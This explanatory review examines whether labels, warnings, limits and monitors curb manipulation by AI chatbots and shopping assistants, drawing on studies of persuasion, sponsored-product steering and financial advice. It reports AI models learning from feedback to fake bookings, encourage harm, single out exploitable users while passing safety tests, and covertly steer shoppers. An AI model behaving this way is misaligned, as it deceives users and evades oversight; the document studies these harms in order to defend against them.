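# Can interface controls limit harm from manipulative AI agents?

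## What interface controls are and how their success is measured

Interface controls change what a person sees or can do while using an AI agent, or when and how often the agent can contact that person, without retraining the model behind it. Examples include a label stating that an AI wrote a message, a daily cap on messages, and a block on any further message once the user has said goodbye. The agents are programs built on language models that talk with people or act for them. They include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, shopping assistants, automated accounts on social networks, and companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

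Interface controls are meant to address two kinds of agent that can end up manipulating people. Some agents steer people towards a choice or belief that an operator set them to promote. Others are engagement-maximising, which means that a developer has trained, instructed or selected them to increase how long or how often people use them.

### Manipulation and persuasion

Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgment, whereas persuasion offers reasons openly. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing definitions along four axes: whether a system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. Covertness is mainly what distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. When a person knows about the influence,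 it is persuasion if they assent to it and what Carroll and colleagues call coercion if they don't.

Intent and harm are harder to use as criteria. Researchers have no agreed way to establish that a language model intends to have an effect on someone, and not all manipulation is clearly harmful. For example, changing the default on organ-donation forms greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone, and many would call that a good result.

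An interface control acts on what reaches the user, so it can work without anyone determining the agent's intent. However, the two parts of the definition call for different remedies. A label can expose a hidden aim, but it does much less to counter a weakness of judgement, because flattery can please people even when they know it is flattery.

### How optimising for approval produces manipulation

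Manipulation can appear in a model without anyone at the company wanting it. A company cannot easily measure whether a conversation did someone good, so it measures a proxy, such as thumbs-up ratings, minutes of use or return visits. Training then makes the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. Some replies score well because they helped the user, and others because they flattered the user or hid a failure. A high score looks the same in either case, so training reinforces both kinds. The company then releases the new version, collects new scores and repeats the process.

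Carroll and colleagues use a causal diagram to show how a recommender system can have an incentive to change its users. At each step, the system picks a post *a* based on the user's state *s* (mood, beliefs, habits) and receives a reward *r*. If training maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, the system can raise the total by picking posts that change *s* so that later rewards are easier to collect. This incentive exists whenever a path in the diagram leads from action to reward through the user's state. In one of their examples, a recommender draws viewers into a long video series, which they then finish because they have already spent hours on it. A system may not act on the incentive if it has too little data or training.

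Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated training a chatbot on user feedback. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been safety-trained, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. Each round of training made replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and replies that got a thumbs-down less likely. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Replies that admitted the error tended to receive bad ratings. The trained model learned to report bookings that did not exist, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users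 who wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users exploitable. The model identified those users from cues in their background text and behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) no longer distinguished this model from the original. Such damage would barely change an average over all users, and judging a warning or a time limit by its average effect has the same problem.

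The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings the ratings are realistic only for certain minorities of people. The models were also small by today's standards. So the experiment shows that the loop can produce manipulation no one asked for, but not how often commercial training does so.

### The interface, the model and the business behind them

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after the chatbot began excessively validating users' harmful or delusional statements (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, *AI Watchdog*, 2026). This was a model-level control, which changes the agent's own behaviour through training or instructions, rather than an interface control such as a label or a time limit in the chat window. Model-level controls can also be much simpler. Stanford (2026) reports that a team there has modified models to flatter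 less, and that telling a model to start its output with the words "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

Interface controls are useful even when the model can be repaired, because only the provider can make the repair, and a provider may be slow to see the fault or reluctant to lose the usage it brings. Repairs made through training can also fail. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, and much of the harmful behaviour survived. They also had a second model filter out harmful conversations before the first could learn from them. The chatbot stopped falsely confirming bookings but began talking users out of booking, which is harder to catch.

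Business incentives shape both the model and the interface. User ratings cost a company nothing to collect, and satisfied users come back. An interface control does not change these incentives, and the veto result suggests how this could go wrong. If a warning lowers the ratings of the replies that trigger it, and those ratings are used to train the next model, that model may shift towards manipulation that the warning does not detect. This is an inference from a simulation, but it is a reason to retest controls after each model update.

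Conversation also makes the interface designer's job harder. On an ordinary website, the manipulative element is usually fixed, such as a pre-ticked box, and a regulator can identify it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that an agent composes its manipulation during the conversation, tailors it to the person and mixes it with real help.

### Three families of control, and who can run them

Labels and warnings give the user information. A label is a fixed, visible mark that states a fact about a message or account, such as "AI-generated" or "Sponsored". A warning appears only when the agent has just said or done something that triggers it, so it needs a detector, which will sometimes miss cases or raise false alarms. Both depend on the user to read and act on them.

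Limits cap time, messages, posts or accounts. They can apply to the user (an hour a day) or the agent (ten posts a day). A limit needs only a counter and doesn't depend on the user noticing anything. But because it ignores content, it will cut off a useful conversation as readily as a harmful one.

Rule constraints are fixed prohibitions or requirements that software outside the model enforces. They suit events that a simple program can recognise. The rule "no further message after a goodbye" nearly fits, though people say goodbye in many ways. A simple program could not check compliance with "do not manipulate", and giving the model that instruction would be a model-level control.

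An agent's provider can install controls from all three families, and it has the data needed to test them. It also stands to lose usage if the controls work, which is one argument for requiring them by law. A platform, such as a social network where other people's agents post, can mark accounts and cap their activity, but it usually cannot see the instructions an agent was given.

The remaining candidate is a third party acting for the user, such as the prototype AI Watchdog. A separate language model reads each exchange between a person and a chatbot, and a cartoon dog beside the chat barks when that model detects a manipulative pattern. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that such a monitor does not share the chatbot provider's incentives. They acknowledge that it has to read every turn of the conversation, and that a monitor able to redirect people could also be misused to steer them. They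 want such monitors to run on the user's own device and face independent audits, but their prototype ran on a server they hosted.

### The chain of outcomes

Researchers can judge any of these controls at six points.

| Outcome | Typical measure |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Share of manipulative messages that people flag, or whether they report having been aware of them |
| Trust | Ratings of the agent, or willingness to ask it again |
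| Belief | Belief shift: the change in a person's rating of a statement from before a conversation to after it |
| Choice | Compliance rate: the share of the agent's steered recommendations that participants accept |
| Time spent | Minutes, messages or return visits |
| Wellbeing | Questionnaires on mood, anxiety or loneliness, ideally repeated weeks later |

The usual argument for a label or warning is that it helps people notice manipulation, so they trust the agent less, believe and choose differently, and end up better off. Each step in this argument is an empirical claim that could be false.

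It is hard to measure whether people notice steering. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes. People also misjudge their own habits. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people had donated from their chatbot histories. The participants were often unaware of how much they relied on the chatbot for personal judgements, and they were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. Even a person who notices the steering may take the promoted hotel because it looks good enough and checking takes effort. Experiments have found that noticing influence and resisting it don't always go together.

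Trust can grow without any change in how sure people are of their beliefs. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. Participants were still more inclined to seek advice from close friends and family than from AI, but this gap was slightly smaller with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Statistically, the difference was explained mainly by people feeling understood, not by their becoming more certain. A control that only corrected false beliefs would not have changed this effect.

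People may also like advice without changing their choices because of it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 572 participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with no one. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed how they split the money.

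Time spent is the most ambiguous of the six measures. Someone who spends less time with a chatbot may be seeing friends, sitting alone, or having the same conversation in a rival app. For social media, Carroll and colleagues suggest a better measure: asking people in advance how much time they would want to spend on a service next month. The gap between their answer and their actual use is more informative than total time. Wellbeing needs a separate measure because people can choose more freely without being happier.

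### Reading the numbers, and what is at stake

Reports of these effects mix percentage-point reductions with relative reductions. If people accept 40 of every 100 steered recommendations and a warning lowers that to 30, the compliance rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of 25% (10 divided by 40). The relative figure is larger whenever the starting rate is below 100%, so reporting it alone can make a modest effect look big.

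The best evidence on how much ordinary chatbot advice influences people comes from a British trial whose results need careful interpretation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, a difference of 16 percentage points (a 27% relative increase).

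The researchers have since enlarged the trial to 6,474 people and three models. ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on a private Japanese website, reports that in the larger trial 75–79% of the advice groups said they had followed the advice, against 55.4% of the control group. The share was still above 65% for the highest-stakes advice. Wellbeing rose briefly after the conversation, but at the follow-up those who had sought advice were no better off than those who had chatted about hobbies.

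The 79% figure comes from self-reports and includes some people who would have taken the advised step anyway, so it is not the share of people whom a chatbot can push into something. Every group had a conversation, so there was no comparison to show how many would have acted without one. The advice was also mostly sound. In the 2025 trial, Luettgau and colleagues found only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those before anyone saw them. The trial therefore measures how many people say they followed an adviser that was not trying to manipulate them. An agent with something to promote might be followed about as often, and it might also be skilled at persuasion. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview by Britain's AI Security Institute of studies with over 80,000 participants, reports that AI systems can outperform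 human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

The 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues bears directly on interface controls because the researchers clearly told every participant that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. Three quarters of the advice group still reported following it. Because everyone received the notice, the trial could not measure how many more would have followed the advice without it.

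## Labels that say a message was written by AI

To measure the effect of a notice like the one in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, researchers need an experiment in which some people see it and others don't. Several research teams have run such experiments with a simple label stating that an AI wrote the message. The label usually makes people aware of this, but it has had little effect on how far written arguments change their minds.

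### An experiment with three author labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,601 Americans a persuasive message about one of four policies: geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes, or the liability of social media platforms. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100, read the message and rated their support again. An AI wrote every message. The researchers randomly told participants that the author was an expert AI model, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author.

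The messages moved views by 9.74 points on average, whatever the label. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The AI label may therefore reduce persuasion slightly, but probably by no more than about a fifth. It did slightly worse than the human-expert label, by 1.04 points, which could easily be chance. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people judged the message to be or whether they intended to share it.

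Disbelief does not explain this result, since 92.0% of the people who saw either label believed it. The AI label was also new information for many readers. Among those who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. Older participants did react worse to the AI label than to the human one, but Gallegos and colleagues found no such difference by party, education, knowledge of the topic or experience with AI.

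According to a preprint of the paper, Gallegos and colleagues generated one message per policy with OpenAI's GPT-4o in June 2024 and recruited participants at the start of July. They asked the model for evidence and expert endorsements, corrected factual errors by hand, and chose policies on which few people hold firm views. Participants read a single message and could not reply. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about emotional or false messages, or about text tailored to one reader. The word "expert" in the label may also have offset some distrust of AI.

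### Why a believed label can leave persuasion intact

A label can weaken an argument only if the reader notices it, learns something from it and sees that as a reason to doubt the argument. In this experiment, most readers believed the label and many learned something from it, but it gave them no reason for doubt. A reader who knows that an AI wrote an argument against drug imports still doesn't know whether its safety claims are true or whether it leaves out contrary evidence, and so can still find it convincing.

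Images are different, because a photograph persuades largely by seeming to record something that happened, and that reason for believing it is gone if an AI made it. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). An AI label would also undercut text that relies on its author's experience, such as a post that begins "as a nurse, I saw this happen". Gallegos and colleagues likewise expect that labels could matter more if AI messages become more personal.

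Much of AI's persuasive strength seems to come from the amount of information it supplies, which a label does not change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

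### Persuasion by an AI that people know to be an AI

In a live conversation, people usually learn nothing from the label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same badge along with the bot's instructions, which were to change the participant's opinion without telling them it was trying to.

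| What participants saw | Average shift towards the bot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label plus the bot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

In the label-only group, 97.8% of people remembered the label. But 98–99% of each group, including the one with no disclosure, said they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30% of the people who had seen no label said they remembered one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had picked policies on which an earlier experiment found strong persuasion, so 13 points is not a typical figure. The label made no significant difference even on the half of those policies on which people were harder to persuade.

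Warning people that a chatbot may try to persuade them reduced its influence, unlike labels that only identified AI as the author, and a general warning may be enough. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Before the conversation, some read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. These notices reduced attitude change by 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take did not significantly increase the reduction.

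These two studies measured attitudes straight after the chat. People who have just read that a bot wants to change their mind may also want to report that it failed, so the lasting protection could be smaller than the studies found.

Giving people reasons to doubt an AI can also make accurate information less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT, which argued for the view most academic economists share. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the opposing party. The strongest version of this message made ChatGPT 28% less effective at correcting the misconception, and people who had read it wrote and argued more. They also trusted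 AI chatbots less afterwards, whereas Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in trust.

Most of the correction remained even after the strongest message about bias, and about half of the persuasion remained when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the bot's aim. People who know that an AI is trying to persuade them are more resistant, but they can still be persuaded. A "Sponsored" label in a shopping assistant is more like these notices than like an AI label, because it discloses a commercial interest.

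### Labels on true and false posts

All the messages that Gallegos and colleagues used were factually correct, so their experiment could not show whether a label helps people reject falsehoods. *Visible sources and invisible risks*, an experiment by Lin and Zhang in the *Journal of Science Communication*, suggests that a label can make falsehoods more credible. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all of them, four accurate and four based on debunked rumours. Randomly chosen posts carried a red notice stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones.

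Careful checking would have lowered the ratings of false posts, and general distrust of AI would have lowered the ratings of both false and accurate posts. Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which makes a false post more believable if it sounds factual. They also suggest that an accurate post loses the credit readers would give a human expert.

A simpler explanation may be that the notice only made readers less sure of their judgement. Lin and Zhang had used a pretest to keep only accurate posts that scored above 3.5 and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so less certainty would move both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale. Under either explanation, the notice made true and false posts harder to tell apart.

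The result may not hold everywhere. Lin and Zhang collected their data between March and May 2024, covered only two health topics and removed usernames, likes and comments from the posts. Participants also knew in advance that some posts were wrong. Lin and Zhang suggest that favourable attitudes to AI in China contributed to the result.

Other studies also find that labels can make accurate text less credible, so labels on text do sometimes have an effect. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubt labelled headlines even when they are true or written by humans, because they take the label to mean that AI did all the work. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly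 offset this.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes disclosure of AI compulsory, with duties for both providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) sets out the main duties.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
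|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI-generated or altered content | Provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated content on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
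| Inform people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

All of these duties now apply. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The amendment also gave older systems the extra four months to add machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Deepfakes from before 2 August 2026 do not need retroactive labels, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

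The duties have gaps that matter for persuasion. A chatbot need not identify itself where its nature is obvious, according to the *AI Act update* from FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation. That exception does little harm if almost everyone recognises a chatbot anyway. The exemption for human review could matter more, because a campaign whose staff check its AI-written articles might not have to label them visibly, however persuasive they are. Gallegos and colleagues checked and corrected their messages by hand, and those messages still moved people by almost 10 points. Machine-readable marks are invisible to readers unless an app or platform detects them and displays something.

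The Commission says the duties will reduce the risk of "deception and manipulation". The experiments better support the claim about deception, at least where people would otherwise mistake an AI for a human. They offer little support for the claim that the duties reduce manipulation by a chatbot that people already recognise as an AI. Some laws also require chatbots to repeat the disclosure, but the effect of reminders over time is a separate question.

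### The case for labels on other grounds

A label can be worth having even if it changes no one's mind. Many people would say they are entitled to know whether a person or a machine is addressing them, and could reasonably want to know even if they would agree with the message either way. In a poll within the study *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, most participants doubted that AI could add anything valuable to public debate, but supported its use if it was explicit and if people knew how the system had been developed. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) also treats transparency as a benefit in its own right, and recommends media literacy education and reduced distribution of some AI content alongside labels.

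A label meant to inform should give people a more accurate idea of who wrote what. Labels on articles and posts do this well, because most readers in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues did not identify the author as an AI without one. Labels on chatbots add almost nothing to what people know about the author.

Labelling only some AI content could undo some of the benefit of labels. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* points out that platforms will miss some of it. Earlier research on fact-checking found that when only some false stories were labelled "false", the unlabelled false stories seemed more credible. If AI labels work the same way, an unlabelled AI-written post could seem more credible because readers assume a person wrote it, and marks on automated accounts would carry a similar risk.

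Labelling rules also give authorities a way to act against impersonation, and there is some evidence that posing as a human can make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had a chatbot argue against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each of them believed. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when the researchers introduced the chatbot as an AI, and by about 13 points when they passed it off as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The chatbot was correcting a false belief, but a fraudster might gain the same advantage.

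However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. The people who remained in that group may have been more trusting, which would exaggerate the gain from impersonation, though they did not differ from the excluded people in age, education or initial belief.

An earlier experiment found no advantage in posing as human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, introduced a chatbot to 955 people either as an AI or as an "expert", and it reduced unfounded beliefs by similar amounts. But the deception was weaker, as only 45% of the people who heard "expert" clearly described a human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI. Ballot and colleagues think the personal importance of health and growing wariness of AI may also explain the difference. The benefit of posing as human therefore seems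 to depend on the subject and on how convincing the pose is.

A regulator can prove that a label is missing more easily than it can prove manipulation. It has to show that an AI produced the message and that the operator did not disclose this, but not what the operator intended or whether anyone was harmed. Operators who deliberately pass off an AI as human will not label its messages. A labelling rule lets authorities punish these operators once they find them, but finding them takes other tools, such as the machine-readable marks.

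Accountability is the weakest reason to use a label that discloses only that a message was written by AI, because the label doesn't name anyone responsible. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, such a label did not turn people against the campaign behind the chatbot. Participants who were told the chatbot's aim and instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties against it, than those who saw only the label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors but do not cover chatbots. They argue that disclosures of a chatbot's aim and instructions should be binding and open to audit, since an operator could misreport its aim.

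## "Sponsored" labels in an AI shopping assistant

Search engines and online shops already mark paid results as advertising. In the political experiments, people resisted a chatbot more once they knew its aim, so a "Sponsored" label might help shoppers in the same way. But a shopping assistant also describes the sponsored product and its alternatives, and the label doesn't cover those descriptions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the most direct test. In that study, a label and a warning together may have slightly weakened the steering toward sponsored products, but most of it remained.

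### An experiment with a real book catalogue

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which they would receive after the study. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest told a chatbot what they wanted, and it showed them five matching books at a time. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

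The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person who was unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The researchers promoted these books in five ways:

- **Search:** sponsored books came first on each page of results.
- **Chat placement:** the sponsored book came first, but every book kept its catalogue description.
- **Persuasion:** the model wrote the descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never mention the sponsorship.
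- **Persuasion with label:** the model pushed just as hard, but participants read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the model had instructions to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion.

Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Participants could also swap their book for $1, and could reconsider after the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books.

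| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with label | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

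Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point gap could be due to chance. The large increase came when the model generated arguments for the sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

### How much steering the label removed

With persuasion by the AI assistant, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% with search, a difference of 38.8 points. Adding the label and warning lowered the share by 5.7 points, or about 15% of that difference (5.7 divided by 38.8). The reduction is only about 9% of the full 61.2%, because that share includes people who would have chosen a sponsored book anyway.

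The 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but the label may still have had an effect. The two percentages have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.5 points, which combine to √(2.4² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 12.6 points less steering to 1.1 points more. The data are therefore consistent with the label removing nearly a third of the steering or none of it.

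Salvi and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of about 10 points. If the true effect were 5.7 points, an experiment this precise would produce a significant result little more than a third of the time. The results do make it unlikely that the label removes most of the steering. The researchers also calculated a wider interval to account for comparing ten pairs of conditions. Even if the label reduced steering by 15.2 points, the largest reduction in that interval, about 60% of the steering would remain.

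The timing of the conditions adds some uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. The search, placement and persuasion conditions ran from 19 to 26 January 2026, and the label and concealment conditions ran from 9 to 11 February, so participants were not randomly assigned to persuasion with or without the label. Both studies used the same recruitment site and screening, so the groups were probably similar. But only the January study ran over a weekend, and a difference of a few points between the groups would matter because the estimated effect is only 5.7 points.

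The experiment also can't separate the label from the warning, since everyone in that condition got both.

### Why people followed labelled recommendations

Only 39.9% of the people who saw the labels and the warning said they noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot favoured. Salvi and colleagues suggest that many people registered that a book was sponsored but did not take this into account when they read what the chatbot wrote about it. The labels did not indicate that the chatbot's enthusiastic descriptions of sponsored books were sales pitches.

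The decisions after the explanation fit this hypothesis. People in the label condition seem to have learned something new from the explanation, since they gave up their books about as often as people who were shown no label.

The low detection figure may have other causes. Participants were asked about "bias", a word some may not use for openly marked advertising, and they were not asked whether they remembered the label. Some may have seen and understood the label but decided that the book looked good anyway, which would be reasonable because sponsored books came from the same search results as the others.

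People may be swayed by an assistant even when they notice it steering them. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 assistant nudged participants towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. About 61% noticed the attempt, and it still had a significant effect on them. Werner and colleagues describe the shift as independent of noticing, but they also report a stronger effect on people who did not notice, so noticing may have helped somewhat. They did not control who noticed, and people who spot steering may differ from others in how easily they are swayed.

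The label may also have been weak because much of the steering happened in the descriptions of non-sponsored books, which had no label. Salvi and colleagues used three language models to classify the tactics in each book description and checked the results against human coders. In the persuasion condition, caveats and discouraging remarks were 55 percentage points more common for non-sponsored books than for sponsored ones, and perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

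People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the assistant talked down the alternatives more. This is a correlation, since the model adapted its tactics to each conversation. But if the tactics did cause the choices, that would help explain the label's weakness. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" can discount the praise for that book, but still has no good reason to want the other four.

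The model used almost the same tactics with the label as without it. Sometimes it even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

A more explicit disclosure might work better. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the card with the chatbot's instructions halved persuasion. It also led people to rate the conversation as more manipulative and to report more counterarguing. This supports the idea that a disclosure has to show people that the argument is meant to persuade them. But the chatbot argued about policies rather than products, and the experiment did not test the parts of the card separately. The readers in the book experiment had also been told that the chatbot would promote some products. Showing shoppers a card with the assistant's sales instructions would test the idea more directly.

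### Concealed persuasion

When the model had to avoid suspicion, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, 20.5 percentage points fewer than with open persuasion. It was instructed to be subtle and to write descriptions of similar length, so it made much less use of the tactics that had seemed to work. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the gap in appeals to the reader's own tastes from 65 to 33. Sponsored books still got longer descriptions, but by 29 words instead of 67. Salvi and colleagues calculate that the measured differences in tactics and language account for over 90% of the drop in steering.

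The assistant kept more of its discouraging remarks about other books, where the gap fell only from 55 points to 38. This may help explain why concealed persuasion still produced 18.3 points more sponsored choices than search, nearly half the effect of open persuasion. Only 14.6% of people in the concealed condition reported bias, close to the 11–12% in the search and placement conditions, where the descriptions were neutral. A seller who feared complaints might accept the weaker effect because fewer people would notice the persuasion.

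The instruction to be subtle reduced steering more than three times as much as the label did. This suggests that requiring an assistant to describe products more evenly could protect shoppers better than marking the sponsored ones. The experiment did not test such a requirement, and the instruction changed several tactics at once. Software could check that descriptions are equally long, but checking that they are equally fair would be difficult.

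### Did people regret the books they chose?

People in the persuasion conditions kept their books at least as often as people who had used search, and no difference between conditions was significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot had truly convinced people, since those who had only given in to pressure should have preferred the dollar.

However, about two thirds of all participants gave up their book for $1, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Most people apparently did not care much about the book they had picked. People are probably easier to steer when they have no strong preference, so the effect could be smaller for purchases that matter more to them. On the other hand, the sponsored books were chosen at random, and a real advertiser could promote products that suited the customer.

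After the explanation, a net 14% of people who had kept their book following persuasion without a label switched to the dollar (5.2 divided by 37.6), compared with about 4% in the search condition. Most people kept their original choice even after learning how the chatbot had influenced it. The experiment therefore shows a large effect on choice but little sign of regret. A shopper loses little by choosing one suitable book over another, but would lose more if the assistant promoted a worse product.

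### When the promoted product is worse

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed an investment choice with a correct answer. Participants first decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

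If someone invests *x* units per period, their final value is:

(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × index growth

Index growth is the same for both providers, so only the fees matter. For someone investing 100 units, A leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 and B leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, before growth. B is better for that person, but A is better for people investing less than about 67 units.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. This rose to 87.2% when a chatbot promoted that provider and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. The 52.8-point gap between the two chatbot conditions measures how strongly the chatbot steered people.

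Another group used the same chatbot but learned that it came from their bank, and that another participant, who played the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. The gap in this group was 54.8 points, so the disclosure did not noticeably weaken the steering. The 95% interval for the change in the gap, calculated from the standard errors that Greubel and colleagues report, runs from about 7 points narrower to 11 points wider, so a large protective effect is unlikely.

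This disclosure was vaguer than a "Sponsored" label and more like a general notice that an adviser may earn commission. Investors did not know which provider earned the bank its bonus, so they could not tell which recommendation to distrust. The treatments also ran one after another, as in the book experiment.

Given the index's average growth in the experiment, choosing the wrong provider cost someone who invested the full 100 units only about 6 pence on average. But the chatbot also swayed people who would probably have chosen well on their own. Among investors for whom provider B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but fewer than half did when the chatbot promoted A.

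For cases like this, Greubel and colleagues suggest that a firm should not recommend a product that never pays more than another with equivalent benefits, unless the firm documents a reason specific to the client. Where funds differ only in their fees, software outside the model could enforce this rule. This would not work for books, which have no such ranking.

### Asking the assistant for a neutral comparison

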